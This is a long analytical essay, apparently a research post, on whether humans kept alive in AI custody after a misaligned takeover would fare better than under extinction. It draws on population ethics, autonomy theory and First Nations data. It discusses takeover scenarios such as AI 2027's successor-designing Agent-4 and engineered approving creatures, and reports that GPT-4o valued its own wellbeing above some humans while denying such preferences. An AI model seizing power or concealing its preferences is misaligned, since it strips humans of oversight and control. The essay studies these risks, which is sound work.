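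For people alive today, the important quantities are how many survive and how long they go on living. Let d be the fraction who die in the takeover, C the average number of further years that each survivor lives in custody, and F the average number that people would live under human control. If extinction means that everyone dies at once, and every year of life is equally good, then

R = (1 − d) × C/F.

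Greenblatt estimates that d is 35% for takeovers that stop short of extinction. With that figure, R is 0.65 if survivors live as long as they would have under human control.

Life extension could matter much more than those deaths. Bostrom supposes that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person alive. If medicine under human control would have let people live another 1,000 years, but an AI that keeps them alive provides no such treatment, R is 0.65 × 40/1,000, or about 0.03. If the AI shared its medicine, R would return to 0.65.

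R could be above 1 if human control came much later than custody. Bostrom notes that someone with a person-affecting view has a reason to want advanced technology quickly, because people may otherwise die of old age before benefiting from it. If 40% of people now alive would die waiting for a human-controlled future, and an early takeover would kill 35% but give the survivors the same very long lives, custody would be slightly better for present people. This assumes that the AI would treat its captives generously, which can't be relied on.

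It is less clear how much present people would lose by having only one planet. Sharing Earth's sunlight among 5.2 billion survivors would give each about 33 megawatts, up from a little over 2 kilowatts per person today. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people with far less money, which suggests most people would lack little. But he also thinks future technology might turn extra resources into greatly expanded minds and billions of years of experience. If well-being kept rising in proportion to resources, R would again equal the human share, even counting only people alive today. Deaths in the takeover would not lower R further, because the same resources would be divided among fewer people.

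The main objection to this view concerns people born later. Almost any major event changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in custody would eventually be entirely different from those who would have lived under human control. People born into miserable custody would not have existed under human control, so they could not have had better lives there. A strict person-affecting view would therefore give the same R whether the survivors' descendants flourished or suffered. Its defenders can avoid this by counting future suffering as bad while denying that missing happiness is a loss. That fits many people's intuitions, but later suffering could then keep R from being positive even if the first generation lived comfortably.

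Some people care about the human species itself, apart from the well-being of its members. If only the species' survival matters, R is close to 1 even in a shelter. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett calls this view species preservationism and says he doesn't find it compelling. Taken alone, it implies that a few thousand frightened people are worth about as much as a flourishing civilisation, so it is more plausible as one part of a theory than as the whole theory.

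### Could the AIs' own civilisation be valuable?

The table assumed that everything the AIs did with the universe would be worthless. In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano discussed when an AI that doesn't share our goals might still be morally valuable. Optimists often compare AIs to children who will go on to live in their own way. Christiano thought an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit was just as realistic.

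Barnett replies that even this could have value. The machines doing the work might be conscious and enjoy succeeding at it. He finds a person's wish for an expensive watch no more admirable than an AI's wish for a paperclip, but fulfilling either wish could satisfy whoever had it. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Humans and octopuses may both have it, even though their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm, and most scientific theories of consciousness describe kinds of information processing that an AI could share.

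Barnett also argues that human control would not be very utilitarian. Few people try to create as many happy lives as possible, and many would keep large parts of nature untouched. He expects that obedient AIs would mostly produce what people alive at the time want to consume. Misaligned AIs would probably learn from human writing and so pick up human moral concepts, even if they didn't share our preferences. He concludes that a total utilitarian has no strong reason to think a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. But he thinks making AIs share our preferences is clearly good for people alive now.

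Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of their book's online companion. They say they would value minds very different from ours, including ones with no human-like body or goals. But they worry that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. It might also prevent any other civilisation from developing within its reach. In a parable, Soares imagines an AI that covers galaxies with elaborate puppet shows and takes itself apart to make more of them, leaving nobody to watch.

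The disagreement depends partly on whether value would arise as a side effect. Barnett thinks consciousness would usually come from ordinary economic activity, whoever was in charge. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. If so, most value would come from somebody deliberately trying to create it, and the happiness of machines that happened to enjoy their work would count for relatively little. Some humans care about creating good lives for their own sake, though Barnett is right that they are a small minority. An AI might care about this too, but there is no direct evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

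Suppose that a unit of resources is worth 1 when humans use it and *a* when the AIs do. Let x be the human share in custody, and let the reachable universe contain one unit. If value is linear, extinction is worth *a*, human control is worth 1, and custody is worth x + *a*(1 − x). Therefore

R = [x + *a*(1 − x) − *a*] / (1 − *a*) = x(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a*) = x.

The value of the AIs' civilisation doesn't affect what fraction of the loss custody prevents. It does change the world's total loss, which is (1 − x)(1 − *a*) instead of 1 − x. For example, if an AI's use of resources is half as good as ours, takeover destroys half as much value.

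In the earlier example where R doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the survivors displaced nothing of value. Here, the AIs would otherwise have used every star that humans hold. If *a* were greater than 1, humans would use the stars less well than the AIs, so giving them stars would reduce the total.

The derivation also leaves out delay. If sparing people makes the AIs lose a fraction t of the universe by starting later, then

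R = x − *a*t / (1 − *a*).

A year's delay makes t about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while x is 10⁻³⁰ if people keep only Earth. Sparing humanity on Earth therefore slightly lowers the total if the AIs' use of resources is worth more than about 5 × 10⁻²¹ times as much as ours. With *a* at a half, R is −2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This follows because, under linear value, billions of human lives are negligible compared with what 80 billion stars could support. Many people will see this as a good reason to reject linear value.

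A valuable AI civilisation is a more serious problem for theories with a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to everything that civilisations from Earth achieve, including the AIs, the AIs could get very close to it alone. For example, suppose humans could reach half the maximum value with the resources that Earth's sunlight provides, and AIs would create only 1% as much value from the same resources. The AIs have about 10³⁰ times that amount of sunlight, so even without us the universe would be almost as good as it could be. Humans surviving on Earth would then raise R to only about x/*a*, or 10⁻²⁸. A ceiling gives a high R only if the AIs would create practically nothing of value, or if the value of a human civilisation is separate from theirs.

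### Does human control deserve a score of 1?

R is 1 for an average future under human control, which may itself be poor. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead compare futures with a "best feasible future", one better than 99.99% of the futures that might happen. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half as much value as that one, counting extinction as zero. They argue that on most plausible moral theories only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, even if people avoid extinction and become extremely rich.

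Humanity might make serious moral mistakes without anyone noticing. People could treat digital minds as property when those minds deserve rights, or give them votes and lose things of distinctly human value. They could fill the universe with bliss that contains no friendship or achievement, when those matter, or devote vast resources to friendship and achievement when only bliss matters. They might give distant galaxies to whoever arrives first. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which of these choices would be mistakes, but they doubt that any choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

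They illustrate the danger with a model in which a future's value is the product of several independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, each score averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. The result depends on multiplying the scores, since adding them would let a high score make up for a low one. Nobody has shown that the real future would behave like the model.

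Even if very few possible futures are highly valuable, one might still be easy to reach if enough people aimed for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers design them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. A free humanity could try to find out what was valuable and pursue it across the universe. People in AI custody could pursue it only within their share, unless they persuaded the AIs to join them.

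In an online discussion, MacAskill says he expects humanity to squander the future even if alignment goes well. He gives the example of someone who thinks problems other than alignment will reduce the future's expected value by half. In that case, custody with an R of 0.4 would achieve only 0.2 of what the future could have been. R would still be 0.4, because it compares custody with what humans would actually do if they kept control.

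R would rise if survivors used their resources better than a free humanity would. Suppose free humans achieved only 3% of what was possible, as in the five-score model, while survivors used their share perfectly. With linear value, R would be about 33 times the share, which for Earth is still only about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. But the AIs' civilisation would then also need to achieve only 3% of what was possible to match ours, which makes Barnett's case easier to make. If it did match ours, *a* would equal 1 and there would be nothing left for R to measure.

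### What if we don't know which theory is right?

A simple way to combine the columns of the table is to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal weight to three theories. On one theory, value has no upper limit, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 times as much as the best feasible future. On the other two, value has an upper limit, and the utopia is worth 0.8 times as much. The average is about 0.53. By this method, the person should be indifferent between a guarantee of the utopia and a gamble with a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction.

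That average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories. The theories don't determine whether it is. Suppose we give equal weight to two views of custody on Earth, a linear view and one on which value has a ceiling and Earth's sunlight is enough to reach half of it. If the difference in value between extinction and human control is the same on both views, R is about 0.25. If instead one flourishing Earth has a value of 1 on both views, human control is worth 2 on the view with a ceiling and 10³⁰ on the linear view. The average value of human control is then 5 × 10²⁹, so R is 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

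Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to doubt the method that produces 0.25. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, someone choosing between options of known size would have had to cut the weight of the linear view by a factor of a billion after learning this. It seems odd to give a theory less weight because more is at stake when scale is what matters on that theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively favour methods that give unlimited value more influence, though they admit that moral theories are very hard to compare. If they are right, even a modest belief in linear value could make R tiny for someone who mostly believes that one good planet is enough.

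## Can people live well when an AI holds all the power?

The values of R worked out so far mostly assume that people in custody would live as well as free people. Whether they could depends partly on how much they would still decide for themselves. People have personal autonomy when they choose where to live, what work to do and what to believe. A community governs itself when its members make its laws and run its schools, clinics and police. Humanity steers civilisation when human choices settle its overall direction. Custody rules out human steering by definition, but it might leave people their personal autonomy and communities their self-government.

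People often have some of the three without the others. Residents of a leniently governed colony may choose their jobs and spouses but have no say in the law. A self-governing village may dictate whom its members marry. Almost nobody alive today noticeably influences where civilisation is going.

The philosopher Adam Bales draws a similar division in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He calls people *incapacitated* if they lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchised* if humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. *Domination* means that someone holds illegitimate power over people, which can happen at any level. In one of his examples, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a good society there, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Those humans are largely disenfranchised, but they can still live well.

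### Nesov's case for a good life in custody

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that spared humans could live about as well as their resources allowed. Factory farming is an obvious reason to doubt this, since humans keep weaker species alive in dreadful conditions. Nesov replies that farmed animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something useful from them, and he explains the treatment of conquered peoples and lower classes the same way. A superintelligence with mature technology would need nothing that humans produce, so it would have no such reason to make their lives worse.

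He also thinks endangered species are a poor guide. They are in danger because protecting them is hard. People have to notice the harm they are doing, coordinate to stop it and put up with any damage the animals cause. A superintelligence with a large enough advantage would find this easy, and it would have nothing to fear from the humans it protected.

Bales gives some support to the first part of this argument. He describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to control people but weak enough to gain from their labour or be threatened by their interference. An AI more powerful than this would have little reason to control people and might leave them alone. But Bales points out that an AI with no use for people also has one less reason to avoid harming them.

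Nesov next claims that an AI could optimise the whole world without coercing the people in it, just as the laws of physics govern everything people do without coercing their will. An AI could make it one of its aims not to coerce people, and could let them continue because they already exist, even if their matter could be put to better use. People's decisions and the consequences would still be their own.

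The comparison with physics is less reassuring than it sounds because an AI, unlike physics, can have plans for people. An AI that could predict how each person would react might arrange their surroundings so that they freely chose whatever it wanted. Nesov needs only the weaker claim that an AI could refrain from this, which seems right, but whether it would refrain depends on its aims.

If the AI decided to keep humanity, Nesov sees no reason for it to look after people badly, since only matter and energy would still be scarce. It could avoid solving too many of their problems, so that they still had meaningful challenges. The remaining limits would come from resources. For example, nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the leading AIs, because that would take more computation than humanity's share could support. In a comment, Nesov says permanent disempowerment is the only harm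 people would have to suffer, because ending it would use resources that matter even to a superintelligence.

All this depends on the AI caring about humans at least slightly. Nesov suggests that people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out or be mistreated if protecting it were safe and took almost no resources. He thinks training on human writing might give an AI a similar attitude towards us.

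However, an AI with no motive to exploit people might also have no motive to treat them well. The owner of a goldfish in a bowl needs nothing from it, but the fish may still live badly because the owner has never wondered what it wants. A superintelligence would know what people wanted, but it might care only that the species continued. One of Nesov's commenters objects that humans have often harmed others as a by-product of pursuing other goals, and mentions indigenous peoples and the effect of Meta's products on teenage girls.

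An AI might also restrict people for its own safety. Bales thinks it might only need to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. But an AI with goals unlimited in time and scale might treat even minor interference as a threat and repress people to prevent it. For an AI with overwhelming power, restricting only a few technologies seems easier to maintain than broader repression. People might then govern themselves in nearly every respect but be forbidden, for example, to build a rival AI.

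### Is a person with a kind master free?

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people are unfree even in Nesov's best case. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if no one has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose master never gives an order can live much as a free person does, but is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Philosophers call the freedom that the slave lacks *non-domination*.

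People in custody lack freedom in Pettit's sense almost by definition, since they live at the discretion of AIs they cannot resist. Bales, who takes no position on Pettit's view, mentions a possible remedy in which a group of AIs sets up institutions that stop any of them from misusing its power over humans, much as a constitution restrains officials. That would protect people from a single hostile AI, but the protection would be much weaker if the AIs as a group could change the rules whenever they liked.

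Power over someone is not always domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach acts for the players' good and with their consent, and they can leave. Survivors of a takeover would not have agreed to the AIs' rule, and if they agreed later, their agreement would count for little because they would have no alternative.

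In *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the same objection to AIs that mean well. This matters for R because people could have a master even without a takeover. Nesov assumes that if humanity has a future at all, it will be under superintelligent governance, whether or not people succeed in making the AIs serve their interests. If he is right, and if people could no longer correct or replace those AIs, then the future with a score of 1 also contains domination. Domination would then explain little of the difference between custody and human control.

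Pettit compares a life under a kind master with a free life, and his argument does not imply that the first is worse than no life. People have often risked death for freedom, but they usually hoped that they or others would live to enjoy it, and after extinction nobody could.

Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), raises a different doubt about a pleasant life in custody. The machine can give a person floating in a tank any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and they would believe these were real. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things rather than just feel as if they were. That would mean good experiences are not all that matters. The thought experiment is not decisive, because someone who learned that their present life came from the machine might refuse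 to unplug. This suggests that part of the reluctance to plug in is attachment to the life one already has.

People left on Earth in an AI's custody would have real friends, raise real children and write real novels, so their lives need not resemble life in Nozick's experience machine. The comparison fits better if the AI arranges their successes. A climber can enjoy a hard route while knowing a helicopter could reach the summit, but a scientist might feel cheated after spending forty years on a problem whose answer the AI had withheld for her benefit. Much the same could happen under human control if obedient AIs could answer every question scientists might ask. Nozick also describes a choice between the machine and ordinary life, and many people who would refuse the machine in that case would presumably choose it over death.

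*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes the stronger claim that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and places everyone under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for a person who cannot make good ones. The AI would give people better advice about what to eat, whom to date and which job to take than they could give themselves. Anyone who ignored the advice would do worse, so people would rely on it and gradually lose the ability to think critically and decide for themselves.

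This suggests that personal autonomy could shrink in custody even if the AI forced nobody to do anything. But Krook's AI is not misaligned. People with equally good advisers could lose the same skills in a human-controlled future, so the process lowers R only if it would go further in custody.

Krook's paper rests on four assumptions, one of which is that nothing compensates for lost autonomy. He supports this with the example of American slavery. In 1857 the pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh claimed that slaves in the South were the happiest people in the world. Northerners also often remarked on how happy slaves looked as they sang in the fields, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had explained in 1845 that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy. Douglass's account is a good reason to disbelieve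 Fitzhugh, but it helps much less in deciding whether real happiness could make up for lost freedom, because the people he described were not happy. They also suffered forced labour and violence, which comfortable custody under an AI need not involve.

Krook defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, with their own motivations and without external control. People in custody who still chose their work, friends and beliefs would keep much of it. Even if they lost all of it, on his assumption the most pleasant custody would rank below freedom but not below extinction, because the dead have no autonomy either.

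### Is it bad in itself to lose control of civilisation?

Bales mostly sets this question aside. He asks whether powerful AIs would disempower humanity, and remarks that some cases of disempowerment might be desirable, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite him when they write that takeover would plausibly be an ethical catastrophe if it deprived humanity of control over its future or of the capacity to lead flourishing lives. Bales treats these as separate losses, and leaves open how bad losing control would be if people could still flourish.

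In a footnote to the Milky Way example, he lists three things that bear on it. The first is whether we are judging before the AIs are created, when people can still decide against it, or afterwards. If the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have more influence once they existed, but people could still have good reason not to create them. The second is whether the AIs would build a morally desirable civilisation in their part of the galaxy. The third is whether morality is "insatiable", so that as many resources as possible should go towards moral ends.

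The last two considerations are mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe. R already accounts for that through the survivors' share, the value function and the worth of the AIs' own civilisation. If we also lowered our estimate of survivors' quality of life because humanity no longer ran the galaxy, we would count part of the loss twice. A further deduction makes sense only if steering civilisation is valuable to people apart from what they would achieve by it. Some people might care about this a great deal, but most would lose little in their daily lives, since they had almost no influence to begin with.

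### Evidence from First Nations in British Columbia

Governing one's own community probably matters more to how people's lives go, and some evidence comes from the First Nations, one of the main groups of indigenous peoples in Canada. Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), used coroners' records of every suicide in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. They matched the deaths of First Nations people to 196 local communities, known as bands. Among Native people aged 15 to 24, the annual suicide rate was 108.4 per 100,000, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province. But 111 of the bands, with just under half of the Native young people, had no youth suicides.

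Chandler and Lalonde suspected that young people were less likely to die by suicide in communities that had kept or rebuilt a connection with their own past and future, which they call *cultural continuity*. They could not measure this directly, so they used government records to check each band for six markers of it. The table gives annual youth suicides per 100,000 in bands with and without each marker.

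| Marker | Bands with it | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial measure of self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils attend a band-run school | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early steps to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control over health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control over police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

The rate was 137.5 in bands with none of the markers, and no young person died by suicide in the bands with all six.

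The striking figure for self-government is based on very few deaths. Only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 over five years comes to two deaths. At the rate of the other bands, there would have been about 13. If the deaths were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 times. But suicides often cluster within a community, and a handful of bands could have avoided a cluster by luck.

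*Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde's follow-up, covers deaths from 1993 to 2000, includes adults, and adds two markers: a majority of women on the band council, and control over child and family services. Each marker was again associated with less suicide, and bands with all eight had no suicides. Roughly 90% of youth suicides occurred in 12% of the bands, and the communities with high rates were mostly the same as before.

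Chandler and Lalonde also checked whether poverty could explain the pattern. They combined six measures, including unemployment, crowding and education, and found a correlation with suicide of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Suicide rates also did not differ significantly between urban, rural and remote bands. These results make poverty a less likely explanation, though the measures were rough and nearly all the communities were poor.

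The effect of self-government is harder to isolate. Every self-governing band had at least one other marker, and all but two had at least five of the others from the original six. Communities that were already doing well may also have found it easier to negotiate with the government. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some third factor could explain both the markers and the low suicide rates. *The RISC research project*, a later study of injuries in the province's First Nations, describes their result as "not causal". *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?* suggests many other possible influences, including depression, off-reserve hospital stays, child welfare policies and unsafe drinking water.

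*Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* makes a different criticism, suggesting that the markers may measure local administrative autonomy or self-determination as well as cultural continuity. That would make the studies more relevant to the question of custody, since survivors might or might not keep self-rule. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* likewise treats five of the six original markers as signs of advocacy, protest and empowerment. It also says that later data replicated the result, but Chandler and Lalonde did that replication themselves, in the same province.

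Custody could be better or worse than life in these communities. Besides ruling First Nations from outside, Canadian governments condemned whole cultures, criminalised religions, banned languages and took children from their parents. Some of the harm must have come from those policies, and an AI might rule humans without adopting similar ones. It could also remove the poverty. People in custody would not live beside a richer, freer human population that looked down on them, although living beside the AIs might feel similar.

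On the other hand, First Nations could go to court, negotiate and sometimes win. Chandler and Lalonde's markers include the results of those struggles, and the struggle itself may have given young people some faith in the future. Self-government granted by an AI as a favour might not have the same effect.

The self-governing bands also remained under Canada's far more powerful national government, so their low suicide rates cannot have depended on full independence. This fits Nesov's picture, in which people live well under a much stronger power that lets them run their own affairs. However, Canada's courts and voters could restrain its government, while nobody could restrain the AIs.

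### How large is the discount?

Let q be the quality of an average life in custody compared with an average life under human control, where 1 means equally good and 0 means no better than not existing. The discount for lost autonomy is 1 − q. For now, suppose the AI neither imprisons people nor alters their minds.

On a welfare-based view, autonomy matters only for its effect on people's well-being. If survivors run their own lives and communities, and the AI shares its medicine, discounting the value of their lives by more than a tenth seems hard to justify. Any loss of well-being would come mainly from anxiety about the AI's intentions and discouragement at living in a world that others run.

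The discount would probably be larger if the AI ran every community itself. If lack of self-government caused the whole difference between 18.2 and 121.0 in the first study, about 1.2% of young people would die by suicide over the ten years from age 15 to 24, instead of 0.2%. An extra death for every hundred young people is terrible, but it would remove only a small part of a population's total well-being. High suicide rates presumably go with much unhappiness among people who survive, which the studies didn't measure, so a discount of a quarter or a third seems reasonable, though it is only a guess. The figures give no reason to think that lives in the worst-affected communities were not worth living.

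On a freedom-based view, non-domination is valuable in itself. Let f be its weight, with 1 − f going to welfare. Custody scores w for welfare and nothing for freedom, while human control scores 1 for welfare and g for freedom. Then

q = (1 − f)w / (1 − f + fg).

If f is 0.3 and w is 0.9, the discount is 37% when people under human control are completely free from domination (g = 1, q = 0.63). If they also live under AIs that they can't overrule (g = 0), the discount is only 10%, the same as on the welfare-based view. Much of the discount therefore depends on how free people would be if humanity kept control.

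Someone who cared only about non-domination would set f at 1. Then q would be 0 as long as g is above zero, and custody would be no better than extinction. Custody can be worse than extinction only if domination is bad in itself, rather than just the absence of something good. If custody scores −1 for freedom, and human control scores 1 for both freedom and everything else, q becomes (1 − f)w − f. With w still at 0.9, q is negative only if f is above about 0.47, so domination would have to matter nearly as much as everything else in a person's life. Few people seem to believe this about the many generations who have lived under rulers they could not remove.

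## Would the survivors be confined or altered?

An AI with a weak motive to keep humans could satisfy it in ways that preserve much less of present human life than the comfortable custody Nesov describes. The table lists six forms of survival, starting with the one that preserves the most.

| Form of survival | Who survives | Cost to the AI | Why an AI might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth left largely alone | Today's people, their societies and the living world | Under a billionth of its resources | It respects what people want |
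| A reserve with a border and rules | Today's people, within limits | About the same | It wants people safe and out of its way |
| A sealed shelter | Today's people, without most of nature | Somewhat less | It wants humans alive but also wants the planet |
| Uploads | Digital copies of today's people | Perhaps a trillionth | Copies need far less matter and energy |
| Stored brains or genomes | Nobody, until the AI revives them | Almost nothing | It may want to study people, or trade them later |
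| Bred or edited descendants | A human lineage, perhaps without today's people or culture | Depends on how many it makes | It wants something that ordinary humans supply badly |

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post about a future that humans control, proposes permanently setting aside Earth or the Solar System as a human reserve, so that people could decide what to do with the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. An AI might make the same promise during a takeover, because people with a guaranteed home have less reason to fight. A border around Earth would confine almost nobody today, though later generations might want to leave.

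A shelter would confine people much more. Families and languages could continue in one, but the oceans and forests would be gone. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, call it a cosmic-scale tragedy for people to end up in a terrarium when they could have filled the stars with life. That loss comes from humanity's tiny share, which R already includes, and the terrarium's inhabitants might still be happy.

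Storage hinders the AI least because it doesn't have to slow down for living people. A person's genome fits in less than two gigabytes, so everybody's would take up about 12 exabytes even without compression. An AI that kept humans only to trade with any aliens who cared about them could store the records until it met some. If it has a 1% chance of ever reviving anyone, storage is worth at most 1% as much as the custody the revived people would live in. Genomes alone would preserve the species but none of its present members, and the new people would inherit human culture only if the AI had kept that too and taught it to them.

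### Would slightly human goals produce a slightly good future?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect an AI to care a little about humans are wrong to picture a good future on a small scale. That might eventually happen if the AI held every human value at a low weight, but if it held only some of them, it might give people nothing they wanted. They mention a thought experiment that shows how much one missing value could spoil. A superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty would find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. They don't expect this to happen.

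The same thing can go wrong if an AI values something that merely tends to accompany humans. Suppose training has left it valuing signs of approval, and that an ordinary person, whose body runs on 100 watts, approves of something ten times a day. An engineered creature that runs on 10 watts and approves 10,000 times a day produces 10,000 times as much approval per watt. The AI would devote all the resources it set aside for approval to these creatures and none to people, whether that share was a billionth of its resources or half of them.

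*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, has two endings, one of which is roughly like this. An AI called Agent-4 designs a successor to protect its own interests, and the AI that eventually takes over kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories. By 2035, Earth has bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in imitation offices all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The AI also keeps genomes and some brain scans of the people it killed.

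The scenario suggests that such a drive might arise when an AI learns to impress and flatter people because this helps it complete tasks. Working out why flattery is useful takes effort each time, so training gradually removes that step, and the AI ends up wanting to impress for its own sake. The scenario acknowledges that it is guesswork by this stage, so it illustrates the argument without adding evidence. A reader of the Redwood Research notes expects much the same result. If some human-related goal survived in an AI that took over, he thinks that 99% of the time it would produce crude simulated humans who constantly praised the AI's work, though he admits he made the number up.

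An AI that wanted real humans might still want to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to conservationists, who would probably remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony from nature if they could. They imagine it separating people so that they can't kill one another, holding humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or letting people change but steering every change towards its own tastes. They give these as examples of how caring could go wrong and don't predict any of them.

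Greenblatt accepts that an AI might fixate on humans because they were so prominent in its training. But he thinks an AI that reflected on this preference would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the state of people now alive. This is one reason he puts only about an 8% chance on many deaths from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

His reply makes the office creatures less likely, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary people to do well. An AI that generalised from human approval to approval by any competent judge would have no use for the creatures or for people. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that even if an AI picked up from human writing a liking for free people getting what they want, that liking would mostly disappear once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. For the survivors to be kept well, the AI's reflection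 would have to turn a crude interest in humans into a concern for what is good for them, and Greenblatt's notes give no argument that it would.

### How have language models weighed human lives?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of language models by giving them pairs of outcomes and asking which they would prefer. They tested 23 models on a set of 500 outcomes, and swapped the order of each pair because an answer can depend on which option comes first. They then gave each outcome x a bell curve of possible values, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers. On this model, the probability of preferring x to y is

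Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of curves predicts most of the choices, the model's preferences are consistent. Larger models were more consistent. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the value that a model gave to N lives from each country, then used it to calculate how many lives from one country the model treated as equal to one life from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

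The logarithm could matter more than the rankings for whether survivors are confined. On such a curve, going from one survivor to ten adds as much value as going from 800 million to 8 billion. If we set the value of one survivor at zero, a shelter with 8,000 people would have 39% of the value of keeping everyone alive. An AI with preferences like these might save a small population and let the rest die if saving everyone was even slightly inconvenient. But applying the curve to all of humanity is an extrapolation, and a model that answers questions this way might not act on its answers.

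Even in the study, the models' answers were only loosely linked to their actions. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had scored highest only a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model. An AI capable of taking over would have been trained differently, and training can change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues moved one model's values towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. They also found that larger models were generally more averse to outcomes in which AIs gained power by force.

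The study therefore provides very little evidence about how an AI would treat people after a takeover, but it shows that a model can acquire definite preferences about humans that its developers presumably never intended. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that AIs would have preferences about humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that those preferences would be strange.

### Does engineered contentment count?

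Suppose an AI alters people so that they enjoy a life they would previously have hated. According to hedonism, wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, so their contentment counts in full as long as they really feel it. If the office creatures in *AI 2027* are conscious and delighted, hedonism implies that their lives are going very well.

Preference theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. The altered people get what they want, because the AI has chosen their wants to match what it gives them. But they used to want other things, which the AI has denied them. A theory that counts only present wishes implies that their lives go as well as possible. A theory that also counts past wishes, or that counts only wishes people form without manipulation, may imply that their lives have almost no value.

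On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Suppose the list contains pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, weighted equally. A creature with all the pleasure it can feel and nothing else would score 0.25, compared with 1 on the hedonist view.

People's wants can also change without an AI altering them. Someone locked up for years may stop wanting to leave, which philosophers call an *adaptive preference*. That person's satisfaction is poor evidence that confinement suits them. But adaptation isn't always a bad sign, since someone who can no longer run because of an injury may find new interests and have an excellent life.

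One way to tell the cases apart is whether the contentment still depends on how life goes. Successful treatment for depression can change a mind a great deal, but the patient still feels happy about good news and sad about bad news. The office creatures would approve of their own mistreatment, so their approval isn't evidence that anyone is treating them well. Asking altered people whether they were glad of the change wouldn't help, because the AI could have engineered that answer too. A hedonist can accept all this and still insist that the pleasure, if it exists, is good.

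Greenblatt's rule avoids the question by counting drastic change without informed consent as death. It also covers any other forced change that the person would consider about as bad as death. The rule makes more sense as a count of people whom the AI has wronged than as purely a theory of personal identity, because people who agree to become unrecognisable change just as much as people who are forced to. But consent would mean little unless people could refuse and stay as they were, because an AI might be able to talk them into almost anything.

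Slow breeding could get around the rule. *Are we the Wolves now?*, another forum post, describes an AI that encourages people with certain traits to have children together and introduces genetic changes under the guise of preventing disease. It might select for docility, calm, or bodies that use fewer resources. After enough generations, humans might differ from us as much as a golden retriever differs from a wolf, even though the AI never altered a living person's mind. Nobody would have died in Greenblatt's sense. On a strict person-affecting view, there would be no victims either, since the docile descendants could not have existed otherwise.

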